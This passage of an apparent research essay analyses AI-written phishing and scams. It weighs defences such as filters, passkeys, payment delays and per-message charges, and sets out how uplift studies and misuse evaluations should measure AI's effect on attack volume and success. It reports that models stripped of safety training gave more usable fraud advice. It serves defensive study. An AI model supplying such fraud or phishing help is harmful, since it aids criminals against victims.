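A more favourable study, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), reports that susceptibility fell by 52% within six to eight months of regular simulations at an organisation with more than 1,300 employees. The study doesn't fully rule out other causes, such as easier test emails, which the San Diego trial shows can have a large effect. It also found that about 70% of the people who fell for one email did not do so again, but this would be common even without learning, since most people don't click on any given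 email.

Clicking on a simulated phishing email and then seeing a lesson may make people slightly more likely to click again. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated campaigns among 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people, but the researchers estimate that the click and the lesson raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

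Everyone who clicked also saw a lesson, so the study can't show whether the click or the lesson caused the increase. The design of the lesson seems to matter. The increase largely disappeared when the lesson appealed to emotion or mental shortcuts, or explicitly encouraged people to report phishing. Lessons that marked the warning signs in the email made the increase slightly larger.

Reporting a phishing email can protect people who would have clicked on it, if security staff remove the other copies in time. Rozema and Davis found that the first report came before the first click in 36% to 55% of the combinations of test email and training group. Training didn't make this more common. An AI tool that writes a different email to each person could weaken this protection, because staff would find it harder to recognise the other emails in the campaign.

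Francia and colleagues recommend making it quick and easy to report suspicious messages, and teaching people that personal details don't prove a message is genuine. The advice is sensible for AI-written spear phishing, but their study didn't test whether such training works.

### Less personal information online

Attackers can't personalise an email to someone they know nothing about, and this was true of almost half of the employees at Braunschweig. Removing all public information about the others might undo the 1.8-fold gain from personalisation. That would cut those employees' clicks by up to 44%, much more than training did in San Diego.

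Removing only some of a target's personal information may not help. The small models tested at Braunschweig handled long profiles badly, so shortening a long profile could make their emails more convincing. A stronger model would probably make better use of the longer profile.

Universities and public bodies have to publish many names and roles, so Czybik and colleagues recommend removing only unnecessary details. Heiding and colleagues suggest removing first the information that helps attackers but has no value to the person it describes.

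### Reducing the harm from each success

Some defences limit what an attacker gains after fooling someone. In the earlier parcel-fee example, AI raised weekly losses to $3,000 by increasing either the number of emails or the click rate. If a delay on payments lets victims recover a quarter of their money, losses fall to $2,250 in both cases.

Phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey or a physical security key, works only on the genuine website. A victim may still type a password into a fake page, but the password alone won't open the account. Codes sent by text message are weaker because a victim can pass them on to the scammer, as the simulated victims did in the phone-scam study by Fang and colleagues. Phishing-resistant login reduces the harm per success if a success means a stolen password, but it reduces the conversion rate if a success means access to an account.

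Czybik and colleagues regard technical controls as the most reliable protection because some people will always click. They recommend requiring a second login step for all critical services, giving each account only the permissions it needs, and dividing networks so that an intruder can't easily move between systems. Their experiment ended at the click, so it didn't measure how much these controls would help.

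Secure login doesn't help when victims send the money themselves, as they do in romance-baiting. A payment delay gives them time to reconsider or ask someone for advice, but a day's delay may do little after a scammer has spent weeks building trust. Cryptocurrency is hard to recover, so the delay has to come before the money leaves the bank.

Rules that make banks reimburse victims shift the loss from the victim to the bank, but the thief still keeps the money. They reduce the total loss only if banks respond by stopping more fraudulent payments. Even if banks don't, the rules may reduce the harm to individuals, since a bank can absorb a loss that would ruin a household.

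### A charge for each message

Charging senders for every message shows how the scale and quality effects interact. An email earns about $0.37 at the control group's click rate of 11.5% and $1.72 at the AI emails' rate of 53.8%, using the $136 payoff and 2.35% conversion rate from the profit model by Heiding and colleagues. The amounts below are net of non-labour costs of one cent for the control email and five cents for the AI email.

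| Defence | Control email | AI email |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.36 | $1.67 |
| Charge of 50 cents | −$0.14 | $1.17 |
| Filter that stops 70% of emails | $0.10 | $0.47 |
| Both | −$0.40 | −$0.03 |

A 50-cent charge makes the control email unprofitable but leaves the AI email with a large profit, because AI raised the click rate. If AI had only made the control email cheaper to send, the charge would still have worked, since that email can earn at most $0.37.

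The filter alone doesn't make the AI emails unprofitable either, but the filter and the charge together do. Without the charge, the filter would have to block about 97% of the AI emails.

A real charge could be much lower, because the model probably overstates what ordinary bulk phishing earns. At 50 cents an email, someone who sends 40 legitimate emails a day would pay $20 a day. When phishers use hijacked accounts, the charge would also fall on the accounts' owners instead of the phishers.

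### How much the diagnosis matters

Defenders who misjudge AI's main effect may waste money. If they expect only more emails, they might introduce the 50-cent charge and still receive the AI-written ones. Similarly, in Lohn and Jackson's model of an attack on a single organisation, the phisher's best number of messages is 26 without AI and nine with it, so a limit of 20 would restrict only the phisher without AI. Conversely, an organisation might retrain all its staff to recognise subtle personal emails when the main change is a large increase in ordinary ones, which a filter could stop more cheaply.

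Using several kinds of defence reduces the harm from these mistakes. In IEEE Transmitter (2025), Márcio Andrey Teixeira, an IEEE senior member, recommends combining message filters, strong authentication to limit the damage, and continuous monitoring. If separate defences cut the number of attempts, the success rate and the harm per success by 30% each, total harm falls by 66%, whichever of the three AI raised.

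In practice, the combined reduction may be smaller, because an email convincing enough to pass a filter may also be more likely to fool the person who reads it. Organisations also have limited budgets, so they need to choose which defence to strengthen next. Secure login is a good first choice for an organisation worried about stolen passwords, because it doesn't require knowing whether AI has made phishing more common or more convincing.

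Identifying which effect is at work matters more for influence operations, where there is no payment to delay and no login to secure. Several operations that Anthropic disrupted had plenty of content but hardly any audience. Against operations like these, making content harder to produce probably achieves less than keeping it away from state media, popular influencers and other channels that already have an audience.

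## How should an uplift study measure each effect?

Choosing a defence would be easier if studies measured the scale and quality effects separately, but few do. Some researchers already distinguish them in theory. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) lists "capability uplift" and "throughput uplift" as separate risks. But capability uplift covers both better skills and a larger number of capable attackers, and more attackers also means more attempts, so it includes part of the scale effect.

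### What current studies measure

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised trial for RAND, commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants attempted three chains of hacking tasks, and half of them could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technically skilled participants. Most estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

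Completion is a form of success per attempt, so the trial mainly measures the quality effect. But a log split needs the ratio of the two completion rates, which can't be calculated from a percentage-point difference alone. An 18-point rise quadruples a completion rate of 6% but increases a rate of 60% by only 30%. The sample was also small. Even with all 157 people in one comparison, the margin of error on the difference in completion could be 16 points either way, and only some of them were novices.

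The trial also offers weak evidence about scale. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were not statistically significant either. The ratios exclude everyone who failed. If AI helps some slow novices finish when they would otherwise have given up, it lowers the average speed of the finishers, so the ratio understates how much AI speeds up any one person. A fair count of attempts per hour has to include the hours spent on failed attempts.

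A month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. These figures are better evidence about scale than the trial's results, because time and cost determine how many attempts an attacker can make. They also show how quickly such a trial goes out of date. However, the target systems had no defenders who might notice an intruder, so the success rate against a real organisation could be much lower.

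AISI's own fraud tests had no human participants. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) sent 14 language models fixed sequences of 12 requests about romance scams, impersonation of company bosses and identity theft. Another model graded the 20,088 responses on two six-level scales. The actionability scale measured how close a response came to material a fraudster could use immediately, and the information access scale measured how far it went beyond an ordinary web search. Responses scored in the bottom two levels 88.5% of the time on actionability and 67.5% of the time on information access. UK AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* concludes that text models currently provide limited practical help with fraud.

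Neither score measures attempts or victims' responses. A ready-to-use message might fool nobody, and a rough draft might still save a fraudster a day's work. Some requests were about reaching more victims, but the grader scored the advice, not how many people a fraudster could reach with it. The overall average can also mislead, because a criminal can pick the most helpful model. Among "uncensored" models, whose safety training has been removed, 22.5% of responses scored four or higher on actionability, compared with 5.6% overall.

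The tests also lack a measured baseline, because experts judged from experience what a web search would find. Mai and colleagues say that comparing the results with unaided searching would strengthen their conclusions. The method is better suited to comparing models with each other, which it does cheaply. UK AISI itself calls human uplift studies the gold standard, but says they are slow and expensive.

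Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a single measure for such studies:

$$
U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people alone}}
$$

*U* measures quality if performance is accuracy or a quality score, and scale if performance is items per minute. If performance is correct items per minute, *U* is the product of the quality and scale effects, and the two can't be separated unless the study also recorded each one. A value of 6 could mean six times as many attempts with the same success rate, or three times as many that are each twice as likely to succeed.

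### Fixed recipients and fixed resources

Separating the effects takes two linked experiments. In the first, researchers draw up one list of recipients and randomly decide which kind of message each person gets. Everyone gets one message, so only the success rate can differ between groups. In the second, researchers give writers the same working time and money, randomly assign half of them to use AI, and count the messages they finish. The two results are

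$$
Q = \frac{p_{\text{AI}}}{p_{\text{base}}}
\qquad
S = \frac{N_{\text{AI}}}{N_{\text{base}}}
$$

where *p* is the success rate with the same recipients and *N* is the number of attempts with the same resources. If harm per success doesn't change, AI multiplies one attacker's total harm by *S* × *Q*.

The messages in the first experiment should be a random sample of those from the second. If researchers send only the best AI messages, they measure the selector's judgement as well as the AI, and they also need to count the time spent choosing.

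Researchers should record human labour, computing and sending costs separately, because *S* depends on their prices. Suppose an expert takes seven minutes to write a personal email by hand, or half a minute to supervise an AI that uses three cents of computing to write one. At the world average wage of $2.25 an hour that Heiding and colleagues use, the same budget pays for 5.4 times as many emails with AI. At the US wage of $34.55, it pays for 12.7 times as many. Separate records let readers recalculate *S* using the wage of the attacker they are concerned about.

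Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition in which the AI works alone. This would show whether the writers contribute anything, and how many messages an attacker could produce with almost no labour. Another useful condition would let writers use AI only for chores such as sorting addresses, so any gain in output could not come from better text. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) uses a similar method to study defenders. Its main outcome, correctly identified malicious emails per minute, combines speed and accuracy. But one group saw the emails in the AI's order of priority without its verdicts, which separates the benefit of the order from the benefit of the verdicts and explanations.

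The writers will not be real criminals. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. They said researchers who study misuse have to recruit stand-ins, such as students or professionals, whose motives differ from those of real attackers. Paying the stand-ins per finished message might make them work more like fraudsters, but it can't reproduce the fear of arrest. It also gives participants working without AI a reason to cheat. *STREAM (ChemBio)* raises this problem about bonuses in uplift studies generally.

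The interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops and holding an "amnesty" afterwards, in which people can admit without penalty that they used AI. They also worried about models changing during a study, and one researcher saw a model begin to refuse more requests after an update. A study should therefore use a fixed version of the model. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals. A study should also record how much time participants lose to refusals, since an attacker with an open model might lose none.

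### Four kinds of message

The first experiment needs four groups to compare AI with both bulk mail and a skilled human. The click rates below are invented.

| Writer | Same text for everyone | Written for each recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4% (bulk baseline) | 9% (expert baseline) |
| AI | 4% | 6% |

AI writing alone adds nothing here (4% against 4%). Personalized emails written by AI get 1.5 times as many clicks as bulk mail but only 0.67 times as many as the expert's. A study that compared them with only one human group would have found a gain or a loss, depending on the group.

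Czybik and colleagues used the same four kinds of email, but most people who got the generic ones had no public information online. To avoid this, researchers can look up everyone first, sort people by how much they find, and randomly assign people in each category to the four groups. People with no information online can't receive a truly personal email, so they belong in a separate comparison of generic emails.

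Each group also needs several different messages. Hydari and colleagues review an experiment by Goel, Williams and Dincelli (2017), in which 7,225 students received emails in eight variants. The average click rate was 13.3%, but the variant about a threat to course registration reached 37.3%. If click rates have a standard deviation of about three percentage points across messages, and each group gets one message, the choice of message alone gives the comparison a standard error of 4.2 points, however many people receive it. With 20 messages per group, the standard error falls to about 0.9 points. It also helps if the human and the AI write about the same topics, as in the trial by Bethany and colleagues.

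### How many recipients are enough?

Suppose researchers want to tell a click rate of 4% from one of 6%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is

$$
n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}
= \frac{7.84 \times (0.0384 + 0.0564)}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}860
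$$

Four groups of this size need about 7,440 people, nearly the whole staff of the university at Braunschweig. Only 4,010 of those employees had public information online, and dividing them into four groups of about 1,000 would give the study only a 54% chance of detecting the difference. Few uplift studies are this large. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants. With two groups of 55, a study could reliably distinguish a 4% click rate only from a rate of roughly 21% or higher.

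Proposed standards would require even more people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter threshold of *p* < 0.005 for new claims, because early false alarms could mislead a young field. That raises the number to about 3,150 per group. Vaccaro and colleagues are more worried about missing a real danger, so they keep the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05 but ask for 95% power, which requires about 3,080 per group. Meeting both standards requires about 4,700 per group.

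Both concerns are reasonable, but a confidence interval is more useful here than either threshold. With 1,860 people per group and click rates of exactly 4% and 6%, the quality ratio is 1.5, with a 95% interval of 1.13 to 2.0. If AI also quadruples the number of attempts, quality's share of the log increase could be from 8% to 33%. Scale is then clearly the larger effect, though the size of the quality effect remains uncertain.

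Showing that AI equals an expert requires a separate sample-size calculation, because a small study can miss a real difference. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. If both click rates are really 24%, researchers need about 1,090 people per group to show with 80% power that the ratio of the rates lies between 0.8 and 1.25. At seven minutes per email, writing the expert group's emails alone would take 127 hours.

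The second experiment can be much smaller, because AI often has a large effect on output. Suppose the average writer finishes 60 personal emails a day by hand and 600 with AI, and individual writers typically differ from these averages by a factor of up to about 1.65. Ten writers in each group are then enough to narrow the estimated ratio to between about 6 and 16.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that statistical power matters less in studies that describe how people work with AI, though larger samples are still preferable. This is fair for studies of the people writing the messages, because watching ten of them closely may reveal where AI saves time and where it gets in the way. But measuring whether 4% or 6% of recipients click requires thousands of recipients.

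### After the click

A study should report results for every stage, from sending and delivery to clicks and data entry, and the number of people who flag the message as suspicious. If the spam filter has been set to let the test emails through, researchers can send copies to test mailboxes behind a normal filter and count how many arrive.

To measure data entry, a study needs only a fake login page that stores nothing. In *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023), 26% of employees clicked on a simulated phishing email and 17% entered data, about two thirds of those who clicked. A study that measured only clicks would miss any effect of AI on the share of clickers who enter data.

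Researchers can't measure harm by stealing money, but they can record, in broad categories, what each account could access or approve, such as payments above a certain size. If AI-written emails fool more payroll officers and fewer student assistants, these records will show a change in harm per success that the click rate doesn't measure.

### Testing at the volume AI makes possible

A 6% success rate from one email per person may not hold at ten times the volume. Recipients may grow suspicious, colleagues may warn one another, and security staff may spot the campaign. However, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) concludes from a study at a large company that many employees will eventually fall for phishing if they keep receiving it.

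Researchers can test whether volume lowers the success rate per email by sending one email per person in some departments and ten per person in others over the same period. If the rate falls from 6% to 4.5%, the volume ratio is 0.75, and successes rise 7.5-fold instead of tenfold. The share of people fooled at least once would still rise from 6% to about 37%, if each email's chance of success is independent of the others. Researchers should report the volume ratio separately. Otherwise, a drop in the success rate caused by volume could be mistaken for evidence that the AI's messages are unconvincing.

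For this test, researchers need to assign whole departments to each group, because colleagues talk to one another. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) reports that employees may have discussed its test emails and become more careful. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* sent its emails at random times during each month and reports that its design minimised the risk of employees warning one another. Assigning whole departments reduces precision, since people in a department tend to behave alike. With departments of 50 and a correlation of 0.02 between colleagues' clicks, the required sample rises from 1,860 to about 3,700 people per group.

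The results would apply best to a campaign against a single organisation. An attacker with ten times as many emails could instead write to ten times as many organisations, whose staff have not seen the campaign before. A full test would vary both the number of organisations and the number of emails each receives.

Combining the invented results shows what the whole design would measure:

| Ratio | AI personal emails against bulk mail | AI personal emails against experts |
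|---|---|---|
| Attempts with the same resources | 1 | 10 |
| Success with the same recipients | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Success at high volume relative to low volume | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total successes | 1.5 | 5 |

(The first column assumes that the bulk sender keeps the number of emails the same.)

### Consent and simulated victims

Asking for consent changes the result, because people who expect a phishing email are harder to fool. Czybik and colleagues did not obtain informed consent. Employees could not opt out of the emails, which were part of a training programme that the university's administration and elected staff council had approved. The researchers justified this by arguing that the study added little risk, since employees would have received generic test emails anyway. They read every email beforehand, removed four, analysed clicks only as anonymous totals and told everyone afterwards what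 had happened.

These are sensible protections, but two of them limit what a study can measure. Anonymous totals don't show whether the same person clicked twice, which the volume test requires. Giving each person a random code and deleting it at the end would be a reasonable compromise. The university also required an advance warning, and Czybik and colleagues cite an experiment by Baillon and colleagues in which people who had no warning clicked more often. If a warning lowers every click rate by the same proportion, the quality ratio stays the same. But warned employees may become suspicious of password resets while still trusting an invitation about their own research, which would exaggerate the benefit of personalized emails.

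Researchers can also ask volunteers for consent well in advance, although those who agree may not be typical. This is probably the only acceptable approach for long scams, because weeks of false friendship can hurt people even if they lose no money. Studies that only ask people what they would do, such as the survey by Francia and colleagues, avoid most of the deception but measure opinions about messages rather than behaviour.

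Simulating the victims avoids the harm entirely. *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (2025) uses language models to play both attackers and victims, and gives the victims different personality traits. Such a simulation can run thousands of conversations and continue them to the point where a real victim would lose money. But the attackers' success rate depends on how trusting the designers made the victims. The ratio between AI and human scammers' success rates is doubtful too, since a simulated victim may react differently to machine-written text than a person would.

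Researchers have compared some simulations with real conversations. *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026) describes Bot Wars, a project that checked 3,200 simulated phone-scam dialogues against 179 hours of human "scam-baiting", in which people pretend to be victims to waste a scammer's time. A match with these conversations shows that the dialogue is realistic, but not that simulated victims give in as often as real ones. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), which also reports a simulation with models on both sides, lists tests with human participants as future work.

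A simulation should therefore first reproduce a result measured in consenting people, such as the ratio between two kinds of message. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a harmless substitute task should explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks it was not fitted to. That is a low bar, because it could leave up to three quarters of the variation unexplained. Simulations are most useful for choosing which messages to test on people.

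### What company records could add

No trial can show how many people take up fraud because of AI. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that risk assessments should include economic measures and evidence of whether attackers adopt the technology. Researchers can use expert estimates for now, but company records could replace some of them.

Email providers and social media platforms see many failed attempts, which payment records and complaints leave out. AI companies see some of the accounts that produce the messages. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence group had catalogued. These records show what attackers try to do with AI, but not how many more attacks AI leads them to carry out. Measuring that increase requires linking records of AI use to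 records of attacks, and Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database for this purpose.

Companies could also learn from their product releases. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that firms often introduce a product in stages, which creates a natural experiment. Suppose a model becomes good at one language six months before another. Scam attempts in the first language rise from 10,000 to 18,000 a month, while those in the second rise from 10,000 to 12,000. Dividing the first language's 1.8-fold growth by the second's 1.2-fold growth gives a scale effect for AI of about 1.5, if the two would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

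Staged releases by country would be less informative, because a scammer in one country can write to victims in another. Email providers, unlike AI companies, can also see messages that criminals write with open models. They could count blocked, delivered and reported messages without publishing the contents.

### Figures every study should report

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends stating each finding with its population, comparison, period and confidence interval. For the invented study, one such statement would be: "Among staff at one university, personal emails by AI got 1.5 times as many clicks as bulk mail over two weeks (95% interval 1.13 to 2.0)." To separate scale from quality, a study should report:

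- the number of attempts with and without AI for the same labour and money, and their ratio with a confidence interval
- human time, computing costs and sending costs per attempt, including failed attempts
- the number of messages sent, delivered, clicked and reported in each group, and the number of people who entered data
- the ratio of success rates for the same kind of recipients, with a confidence interval, against both bulk mail and a skilled human
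- the success rate at low volume and at the volume AI makes possible
- the harm per success, or a statement that the study assumes it stays the same
- the model's exact version, the dates of the study and the time lost to refusals
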